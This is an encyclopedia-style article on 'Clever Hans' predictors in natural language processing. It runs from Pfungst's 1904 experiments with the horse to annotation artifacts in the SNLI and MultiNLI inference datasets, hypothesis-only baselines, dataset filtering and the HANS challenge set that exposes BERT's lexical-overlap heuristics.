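# Clever Hans predictors in natural language processing: annotation artifacts and heuristics in language benchmarks

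## The horse Clever Hans and the language tests named after his trick

A Clever Hans predictor is a machine-learning model that gets right answers by using a cue unrelated to the ability being tested. The cue can be any surface feature, such as a single word, that happens to occur with the right answer in a set of examples. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was watching the people who questioned him. In 2018 and 2019, several studies in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, found that language models could similarly score well on tests of inference and argument by using accidental patterns in the test data. Researchers call many of these patterns annotation artifacts because they come from how people wrote or labelled the examples.

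### Pfungst's experiments

Hans belonged to a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, who showed him free of charge in a courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot and by nodding or shaking his head. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also appeared to read German, tell the time and name musical notes. Many people suspected fraud, but Hans answered strangers while his owner was away. A group of thirteen men examined the case in September 1904 and found no trick.

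The psychologist Carl Stumpf began a closer investigation that October, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst reasoned in *Clever Hans* (English translation, 1911) that if the horse could think, he should be able to answer a question whose answer nobody present knew. So Pfungst showed him number cards that no person could see, and alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame a failure on tiredness or a bad mood. Hans got 98% of the 42 ordinary trials right and 8% of the 49 trials with cards hidden from people. For addition, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered a second, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31 right.

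The horse evidently needed something from the people around him, and Pfungst looked for it one sense at a time, starting with sight. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been a muddle. In 39 of 108 nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual sign at all. (A cue that the experimenter has only half removed can be worse than one left in place, since the result looks like a clean test.)

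Hans took his cue from tiny movements by the questioner. After posing a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times.

Pfungst could test Hans without settling what goes on in a horse's mind. He removed the suspected cue, kept everything that real counting would require, and checked whether Hans could still answer correctly.

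### The name moves to machines

The phrase "Clever Hans predictors" comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Both scored very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers computed heatmaps showing which pixels contributed most to the decision on individual pictures. On a horse picture, one classifier, a deep neural network, relied on the horse and its rider. The other, an older kind of model, relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the older model's decision considerably but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

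None of this had been visible in the test scores. Researchers still use the term "Clever Hans". *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) applies it to models that classify clinical speech recordings, where the recording conditions alone can carry a strong signal. Other researchers use the term "shortcuts", which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats as the same thing.

In 2019, the NLP researcher Benjamin Heinzerling applied the horse's name to language models in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, an article in The Gradient. He was responding to a finding that Google's language model BERT scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension by relying on cue words such as "not". Heinzerling wanted dataset builders and model builders to check how scores change when they remove part of the input, shuffle the words, or replace nouns and verbs with random ones.

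Testing a model on only part of the input reverses Pfungst's test with blinders. The blinders removed the cue and kept what counting requires, whereas this check removes what the task requires and keeps any remaining cues. If the model still answers correctly, it cannot be using the intended ability. Pfungst in effect tried this too, and Hans answered just as correctly when Pfungst asked no question, aloud or silently.

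### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence on language models concerns one task, natural language inference (NLI), which older papers call recognizing textual entailment. A model receives two sentences, a premise to accept as true and a hypothesis to judge. It must choose "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if neither holds.

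Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, gives the example premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" follows from it, "A woman is sleeping" contradicts it, and "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral because it may or may not be true. The standard is looser than in logic. Under the guidelines for an early dataset, annotators were to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain, and "A woman is sleeping" contradicts the premise only if both sentences describe the same woman at the same moment.

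Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that NLI can measure understanding because the task demands little else that is difficult. A translation or dialogue system has to do other difficult things besides understanding language, so its failures are hard to interpret. An NLI system only has to pick one of three labels. The one hard part left, they argued, is working out what the sentences mean, which includes handling quantifiers, tense, pronouns, ambiguity and the difference between what is true and what somebody believes. Goldberg made a stronger claim, quoted by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, that solving NLI "perfectly entails human level understanding of language".

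Researchers built their tests accordingly. Four of the nine tasks in *GLUE*, a widely used language benchmark by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), were inference tasks. Goldberg's remark is plausible, but it is about solving the task perfectly. Researchers had only a percentage score on a particular dataset, and whether that score measured ability at the task depended on how people had made the data.

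### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

Neural networks need many examples, and the older hand-labelled inference sets had fewer than a thousand each. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) solved this shortage in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* by paying people to write the hypotheses. About 2,500 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk produced the 570,152 sentence pairs in their Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI).

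Each worker saw a photo caption, without the photo, and filled in three fields: a caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In the instructions, the example caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (possible), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (false). The original caption became the premise, and the worker's sentences became the hypotheses, each labeled according to the field it was written in.

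MultiNLI, which Williams and colleagues built to be more varied, has about 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. The procedure was nearly the same, and 387 workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used both sets to evaluate large language models.

Both teams checked their labels. For SNLI, four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs again, and at least three of five people agreed on a label for 98% of those pairs. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but it doesn't show whether someone could guess a label from the hypothesis alone, because the checkers saw both sentences.

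Asking for one sentence per label also kept the three labels nearly equal in number. This keeps the majority-class baseline, the accuracy a program gets by always giving the most common label, close to one third. It is 34.3% on SNLI, and 36.5% and 35.6% on the two MultiNLI test sets. The baseline shows only what a program can achieve by ignoring its input, so it doesn't account for a program that looks for a few telltale words. Researchers commonly used it as the floor for judging scores, which made a model at 80% seem to have learned a great deal about inference.

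### Training, fine-tuning and the shared source

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the program, until its outputs match labels that people have supplied. For each premise and hypothesis, the program computes a probability for every label. A loss function turns these probabilities into a penalty, typically −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the program gave to the right label. The training procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over many thousands of examples. Any parameters that lower the penalty are acceptable, even if the program ignores the premise or the meaning of the sentences.

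Earlier NLI models typically started from ready-made representations of single words and learned the rest from the labelled pairs. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pretrained the model on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. They hid 15% of the word pieces and trained the model to predict them, and also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another. Then they fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on labelled examples of one particular task.

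For NLI, both sentences go into BERT together, and the model condenses the pair into a list of numbers, *C*, which has 1,024 entries in the larger version. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, a table of weights *W* with a row for each of the three labels, and computes the label probabilities as softmax(*CW*ᵀ). The product gives each label a score, and softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Fine-tuning adjusts the new layer's 3,072 weights and all 340 million parameters from pretraining. The fine-tuned model scored 86.7% on MultiNLI, 4.6 points above the previous best.

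Pretraining thus gave BERT a good deal of information about English before it was trained on any labelled pairs. It still had to learn from those pairs which parts of that information to use for NLI, and the pairs contained the crowd workers' habits along with the inferences.

The test examples contained the same habits because researchers usually collected one dataset and split it at random into training and test sets. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives the word "not" as an example. Workers often negate a sentence when asked to contradict it, but seldom when asked to write something that follows from it. As a result, "not" in the hypothesis is correlated with the label "contradiction". This correlation is not a valid rule of inference, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

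Consider a model that applies the rule anyway. On the test examples whose hypothesis contains "not", its accuracy is the share of them that are contradictions, and a random split makes that share about the same as in training:

accuracy on these examples = P(contradiction | "not") in the test set ≈ P(contradiction | "not") in the training set

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 such test examples are contradictions. The model scores 80% on them without comparing any hypothesis with its premise. A second model that does compare the two sentences, but gets one example in five wrong, also scores 80%. Either score could be taken as evidence of understanding. More test examples from the same source would only make the 80% estimates more precise.

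Training does not favour the second model either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out that a heuristic, a simple rule that is right on most examples but wrong in general, already keeps the loss low, so training puts little pressure on a model to learn anything better.

The builders of both datasets took precautions. In SNLI, no photo caption appears in more than one part of the split, so a model cannot succeed by memorising premises. MultiNLI has a second, "mismatched" test set from five genres that are absent from the training data, and BERT scored 85.9% there, almost as high as on the familiar genres. That is evidence against overfitting to the subjects and styles of the training genres. But the two test sets differ in the source of their premises, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both in response to the same three requests. A cue that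 comes from those requests can therefore appear in the training data and in both test sets.

A model that outscores people on a benchmark may still lack the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Some models scored higher than human annotators on the test data, but Linzen notes that the models had first been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples with the same quirks, while the people had only their general knowledge of the language.

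Hans's exhibitions had the same defect. The questioners who knew the answer also moved their heads at the right tap, so more correct answers could not show whether Hans was using skill or following the cue. Separating the two required a different test. For NLI, the easiest change was to hide the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues did this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), and a simple classifier still predicted the label correctly far more often than the majority-class baseline.

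## Tests that withhold the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and neighbouring word pairs, on hypotheses and labels alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, almost twice the majority-class baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on unseen genres, which suggests that the cues came from what the workers were asked to write.

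Researchers call such a model a hypothesis-only baseline. It is one kind of partial-input baseline, a model given too little of each example to do the task as intended.

### Which words give the label away

To find the cues, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

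The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if the word had nothing to do with the label. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about that label. Rare words distort the measure, since a word that appears only five times, all in contradictions by chance, would rank near the top. So the researchers added 100 to every count, which turns counts of 5, 0 and 0 into 105, 100 and 100 and lowers the word's score almost to zero.

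The words "nobody", "no", "never", "sleeping" and "cat" are disproportionately common in contradictions. "Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photos show dogs. For neutral hypotheses, workers tended to add something the caption left open, such as an adjective like "tall" or "sad", or a purpose, as in a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For entailed hypotheses, they replaced a specific word with a general one, so that a dog became an "animal" and a guitar an "instrument". Additions lengthen a sentence and generalisations often shorten it, so length is also a cue. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

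The sample answers in the SNLI instructions have the same features. The true one uses "animals" and "outdoors" and gives no number, and the possibly true one includes a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. That is plausible, but they did not test it by rerunning the task with a different example.

The word "sleeping" shows how a single cue works. Poliak and colleagues, who ran hypothesis-only tests at the same time, used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. In their SNLI count, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, with a share of 0.88 for contradiction. That is 95 contradictions, compared with about 36 for an uninformative word. All 95 labels may be correct. The photo captions mostly describe people doing things that a sleeping person isn't doing, so a worker in a hurry can contradict almost any caption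 by writing that someone is sleeping.

A single word adds little to a classifier's accuracy, though. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports that "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in 133,629 SNLI training pairs, with 84% of those occurrences in contradictions. A program that guessed at random except when it saw "sleeping" would gain less than one percentage point over pure guessing. Even a classifier restricted to the ten most informative words barely beat the majority-class baseline on SNLI. The 67% accuracy comes from many weak cues added together, so nobody would notice them by reading examples one at a time.

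### Ten datasets, and two kinds of cue

Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone from ten inference datasets. In two of these, people wrote the hypotheses ("elicited"). In five, a program or a rule supplied the sentence pairs and people only labelled them ("judged"). Researchers had converted the other three automatically from data for other language tasks ("recast"). The table gives percentage accuracy on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where it gives accuracy on the development set whose genres match the training data.

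| Dataset | Group | Pairs | Hypothesis-only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
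| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The baseline beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. The margin was largest on SNLI, at almost 35 points, followed by SPR at 21 and MultiNLI at 20. On the other four, it gave the most common label every time. Those are the four smallest datasets, so the network may have had too few examples to learn from. Single words in MPE also seem to reveal little about the label, because even the most predictive ones are spread fairly evenly over the three labels.

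On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat both the majority-class baseline and the best published result, 80.6%, which came from a system that was given both sentences. SPR asks whether somebody or something in an event had a certain property, such as being aware or sentient. Without any premise, the model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. It failed when the subject was "Some" or "Each side", where only the premise can show what the words refer to. Experts are people and campaigns are not outside SPR too, so a model that uses this knowledge isn't exploiting an accident of the dataset, even though it isn't inferring anything from a premise.

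The cue in FN+ is accidental. Its builders made the hypotheses by swapping a word in the premise, and the wrong swaps often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those the model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, against 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. The model had apparently learned to associate bad grammar with non-entailment. Finding this difference between SPR and FN+ required reading the examples, because the accuracy figures could not have revealed it.

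### Easy and hard examples

A high hypothesis-only score raises the question of what full-input models, which see both sentences in training and testing, have learned from the same data. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into Easy examples, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard examples, which it had not. The best of the three full-input models they tested, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on Easy examples and 72.7% on Hard ones. On the familiar genres of MultiNLI, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively.

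They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it, because an example can be easy for more than one reason. Inferring "animal" from "dog" is easy, whether or not the word "animal" also hints at the label.

The Hard score also counts in DIIN's favour. By construction, fastText scores 0% on the Hard examples, so a model that merely copied it would too. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right. Subtler cues in the hypotheses that fastText missed could explain some of that, but probably not most of it. BERT is much better than fastText at picking up cues in hypotheses, yet *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that it got only 70.1% on SNLI without premises. DIIN's 86.5% is far above that, so it must have been using the premise.

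### Changing the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline is a separate model from the one trained on full inputs, and it can only use cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare it to a person learning a task from examples that are missing the relevant part. That person would learn the tricks, but might learn the task if given the whole examples.

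Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by rewriting the premises of 300 SNLI examples so that the label changed but the hypothesis stayed the same, with 50 edits for each way of turning one label into another. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had originally got right, so that the hypotheses were likely to contain cues pointing to the old label. In one example, the original premise had a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

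RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on ordinary SNLI pairs and usually labeled the edited examples correctly. It was right on 90% of the contradictions that had become entailments and on 76% to 78% of four other groups, but on only 42% of the neutral examples that had become entailments. Its average was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. So the model did use the premise, though the old cues may still have caused some of its errors. The bag-of-words model, which saw both sentences, scored 16%. That score exaggerates its weakness, because the same model was used in picking the examples, and each edit changed the correct label, so repeating an answer that had been right would now be wrong.

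Hand-editing limits a test to a few hundred examples. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the editing by replacing each premise with a random one from the same dataset. "The other men were shuffled around" might follow from its own premise, but it doesn't follow from "The dog barked". They counted how often a model's answer changed when it had originally answered "entailment" or "contradiction".

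When given a new premise about something else, models trained on RTE, a small older inference set, changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time, but models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. Models that answer questions about a passage changed their answers over 95% of the time, although partial-input baselines did very well on the same data. A model trained on a dataset full of cues therefore doesn't necessarily depend on them. As the language model GPT-3 received more worked examples from MultiNLI in its prompt, its accuracy rose, but the share of answers it changed fell from 93% to 62%.

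The test could not cover SNLI, because so many captions mention a man or a woman that a random premise often seems to describe the same person as the hypothesis. In a check of 50 swapped pairs, only 70% were neutral. A model that only looks for words shared by premise and hypothesis would also pass the test, since a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

### When the baseline fails

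The hypothesis-only test misses cues that lie in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of SNLI. They made three copies of each example, one per label, and replaced the premise in each copy with the name of its label. Every hypothesis then occurs equally often with each label, so no hypothesis-only model can beat chance, but a model that sees the premise can read the answer from it.

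A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so they built a second version with code words. The premise contains A, C or E, and the hypothesis contains B, D or F. A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral, and A with F means contradiction. They assigned labels to the other six combinations so that every letter occurs with every label. The two code words together determine the label, but neither alone helps predict it.

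Real data can have milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave BERT the hypothesis and one word of the premise, its last noun, and accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The extra word solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". In the training data, children near a camera tend to be smiling, so the model answered "contradiction", which was right. (People do smile at cameras, so this cue is perhaps closer to the knowledge in SPR than Feng and colleagues allow.)

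Their caution applies to new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference test about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of Google's open model Gemma reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 77% to 88% when given both sentences, but only 21% to 29% when given the hypothesis alone. Because the hypothesis-only scores are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, its creators infer that the data are robust against simple artifacts. The result is good evidence that obvious words such as "nobody" don't give away the answer, but it does not rule out that some pattern across the two sentences does.

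### Deleting and rebalancing examples

Gururangan and colleagues warned against repairing a dataset by deleting the examples that a baseline gets right. If most hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions and all of those contradictions are deleted, the remaining hypotheses with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue for the opposite conclusion. Deletion also removes sound inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal", because the fault is in the mix of examples rather than in any single one.

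Other researchers tried a more elaborate form of deletion anyway. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studied AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a dataset at random, trains simple classifiers on one part and tests them on the other. The classifiers use RoBERTa's internal representation of each example. AFLite scores each example by how often the classifiers get it right, deletes the most predictable ones, and repeats the process on the rest. On SNLI, it kept 182,000 of 550,000 training pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% on the original data to 62% on the filtered data.

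Training on the smaller, filtered SNLI did help on some tests. After further training on Adversarial NLI, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool existing models, RoBERTa scored 65.1% on the first round if it had started from the filtered SNLI, compared with 58.5% if it had started from the full set. The gains on the two later rounds were smaller. These gains show that the filter removed something that had hindered learning.

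The 62% is harder to interpret because AFLite had deleted the examples that RoBERTa's representations made easy, so RoBERTa was bound to do worse on the rest. Filtering with a different model would have produced a different test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found on two question-answering datasets that fewer examples survived when the filter used a stronger model. Scores on filtered tests have also risen quickly as new models appeared. Schwartz and Stanovsky recount in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that the first models scored 59% on SWAG, a commonsense test filtered in a similar way, and BERT soon reached 86%.

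Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing, which means adding examples until each cue occurs equally often with every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that this can be done fully. In their toy training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word is a cue. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and then it gets "not very good" wrong. Balancing the word pairs too would leave nothing to learn from these phrases. They also think some of what balancing removes is worth keeping, such as the default assumption that people are happy to receive a gift.

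Balancing can still remove a particular cue. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, kept SNLI hypotheses with telltale word pairs and had GPT-5-mini rewrite their premises so that the label changed. Each hypothesis appears twice with different labels, so a hypothesis-only model can never get both right. A small model that saw both premise and hypothesis scored 89.4% on ordinary SNLI and got both labels right for 63.5% of the pairs. Further training on a mixture of such pairs and ordinary examples raised the latter figure to 81.0% and lowered the ordinary SNLI score by one point. Some of the gain may come from learning patterns in GPT-5-mini's writing, since the same procedure produced the training and test pairs.

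### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write hypotheses for much less money than crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models from 2023 almost the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. BERT scored 96% on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral's, against 72% on a matching part of SNLI.

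GPT-4's labels were about as reliable as SNLI's, but its hypotheses were far more repetitive than those written by crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels and with 92.7% of SNLI's. The training set GPT-4 generated had about 44,500 contradictions, more than 10,000 of which contained the phrase "swimming in a pool". Ten words were enough to classify over 60% of the hypotheses from each of the three models. The generated hypotheses also shared some patterns with human-written ones, since BERT trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, better than on SNLI itself.

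Several give-away words, including "There", "catch" and "couch", came from the sample answers in the instructions. This somewhat supports the suspicion that the same example had primed the human workers, though language models are known to copy from their prompts and people may do so less.

*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) got better results with a different procedure. GPT-3 wrote new pairs modelled on MultiNLI examples for which a trained classifier's predictions had been inconsistent. Software kept the pairs most likely to be difficult, and people then labelled them and corrected the wording where necessary. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equal amount of MultiNLI. One likely reason is that people labelled the finished pairs, so the labels did not depend entirely on what GPT-3 had been prompted to write. Some words were still correlated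 with labels, but apart from "no" and "not" they were mostly new ones, such as "second" and "was", and Liu and colleagues could not readily explain them.

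## Test sentences built to defeat a heuristic: HANS

Withholding the premise can only expose cues in the hypothesis. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues tested for a cue that involves both sentences, the words they share. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by understanding the passive, or just by noticing that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", it no longer entails the hypothesis, and only the first method gives the right answer. The researchers used sentences like these to build a challenge set, a group of test examples on which a suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer. They called it HANS, which is short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems and is also the horse's name.

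### Three nested heuristics

The lexical overlap heuristic is the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, in any order. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

The subsequence heuristic accepts only hypotheses whose words appear consecutively in the premise, in the same order. It fails when the premise is "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis is "The actor danced". The heuristic accepts the hypothesis, but the premise says that the doctor danced.

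The constituent heuristic also requires those words to form a grammatical unit of the premise, such as a whole clause. "The artist slept" is a clause of "If the artist slept, the actor ran", but the full sentence leaves open whether the artist slept.

Every constituent of the premise is a subsequence of it, and every subsequence is made of the premise's words. A model that follows the overlap heuristic will therefore also make the mistakes that the subsequence and constituent heuristics cause.

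The MultiNLI training data contain few counterexamples that would steer a model away from these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that the overlap heuristic labels correctly and 261 that it labels wrongly. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Of the 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those correctly and still keep the overlap heuristic if it learns a second rule, that dropping a negation means contradiction.

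That leaves 128 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic in a training set of 392,702. Applying the heuristic wherever possible would therefore make a model mislabel fewer than 0.1% of the training examples. It would add about as few errors, proportionally, on an ordinary test set.

### How the test works

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with words in 1,000 different ways, producing 30,000 examples, half of them entailed and half not. For example, the template "The N₁ P the N₂ V", with two nouns, a preposition and a verb, yields premises such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", paired with the hypothesis "The actor ran".

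The researchers also chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise, as a hypothesis-only baseline might. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each construction the templates need. It would be unfair to test a model on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" if it had only seen "believed" with a person as its object.

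HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, though most readers would assume not. When the right answer is "non-entailment", a model trained on three labels is marked correct for either "neutral" or "contradiction".

The scores for the entailed and non-entailed halves have to be reported separately. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, so its overall score is 50%, the same as random guessing. A score near zero on the non-entailed half is stronger evidence of a heuristic than a score near 50%, because a model that found the sentences too hard and guessed would score well above zero.

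### The results in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN works from a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The fourth is the smaller version of BERT. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
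|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models labeled nearly every HANS example "entailment". They did not do this on MultiNLI, where it would have given an accuracy of only about one third, so something about the HANS sentences triggered the answer.

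BERT's accuracy varied widely across the templates behind these averages. It got 39% right on conjunctions, where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% right on subject-object swaps, where "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". A sentence with an "if" or "unless" clause entails neither that clause nor the main clause. BERT got this right about half the time when the hypothesis was the "if" or "unless" clause, but never when it was the main clause.

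People find HANS fairly hard too. Three linguists averaged 97%, but 95 crowd workers averaged only 76%, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who missed an easy control question. Crowd workers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MultiNLI. Some HANS sentences resemble ones that psychologists use because they mislead readers. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. But the crowd workers were about as accurate on entailed examples (75%) as on the rest (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why the models failed only on the non-entailed half.

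### Was it the training data?

The models might have been unable to represent who did what to whom, or MultiNLI might not have taught them to use that information. The second explanation is more likely for BERT. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier tests in which the same version of BERT matched verbs to their subjects well, which requires telling a subject from an object.

They checked this by adding 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates to the MultiNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. After retraining, BERT scored 100% in all six categories, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. DA, which cannot see word order, still scored only 26% on non-entailed overlap examples, as expected. BERT's MultiNLI score did not drop. So the architectures other than DA could handle these sentences, but had not learned to from the original training data.

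However, the models might have memorised the templates. To check, the researchers retrained them while withholding six templates at a time, then tested them on those six. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps without any swaps in training, but only 8% on non-entailed conjunctions, less than before the extra training.

BERT did worst on passives. When the added data contained non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, it scored 0% on the entailed ones, all of which it had previously got right. When the added data contained only entailed passives, it scored 0% on the non-entailed ones. BERT had apparently learned another heuristic, giving the same answer to any passive premise.

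The extra data also helped on a separate set of sentences comparing two things, such as a cat that is "not more nasty than" a dog. On the non-entailed examples, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Counterexamples in the training data can evidently stop a model from relying on a heuristic, but what it learns instead may be nearly as narrow.

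### One hundred BERTs

All of these BERT figures come from particular training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained model and the same data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the new top layer and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models performed almost identically on MultiNLI, scoring from 83.6% to 84.8%, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. On all non-entailed overlap examples together, they ranged from 5% to 55%. The researchers' explanation is that many parameter settings fit MultiNLI equally well, so small random differences in training determine which one a model ends up with. Few training pairs contradict the heuristic, which fits this explanation.

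The 0% in the first experiment was therefore one result from a wide range, and some of the 100 models did much better, so it doesn't show that BERT cannot tell a subject from an object. With this much variation, one run of each isn't enough to rank two architectures. But every run scored at least 93% in each of the three entailed categories, at most 4% on non-entailed passives, and at most 24% on the non-entailed subsequence or constituent examples. These results support the claim that BERT leans heavily towards "entailment" on such sentences after training on MultiNLI.

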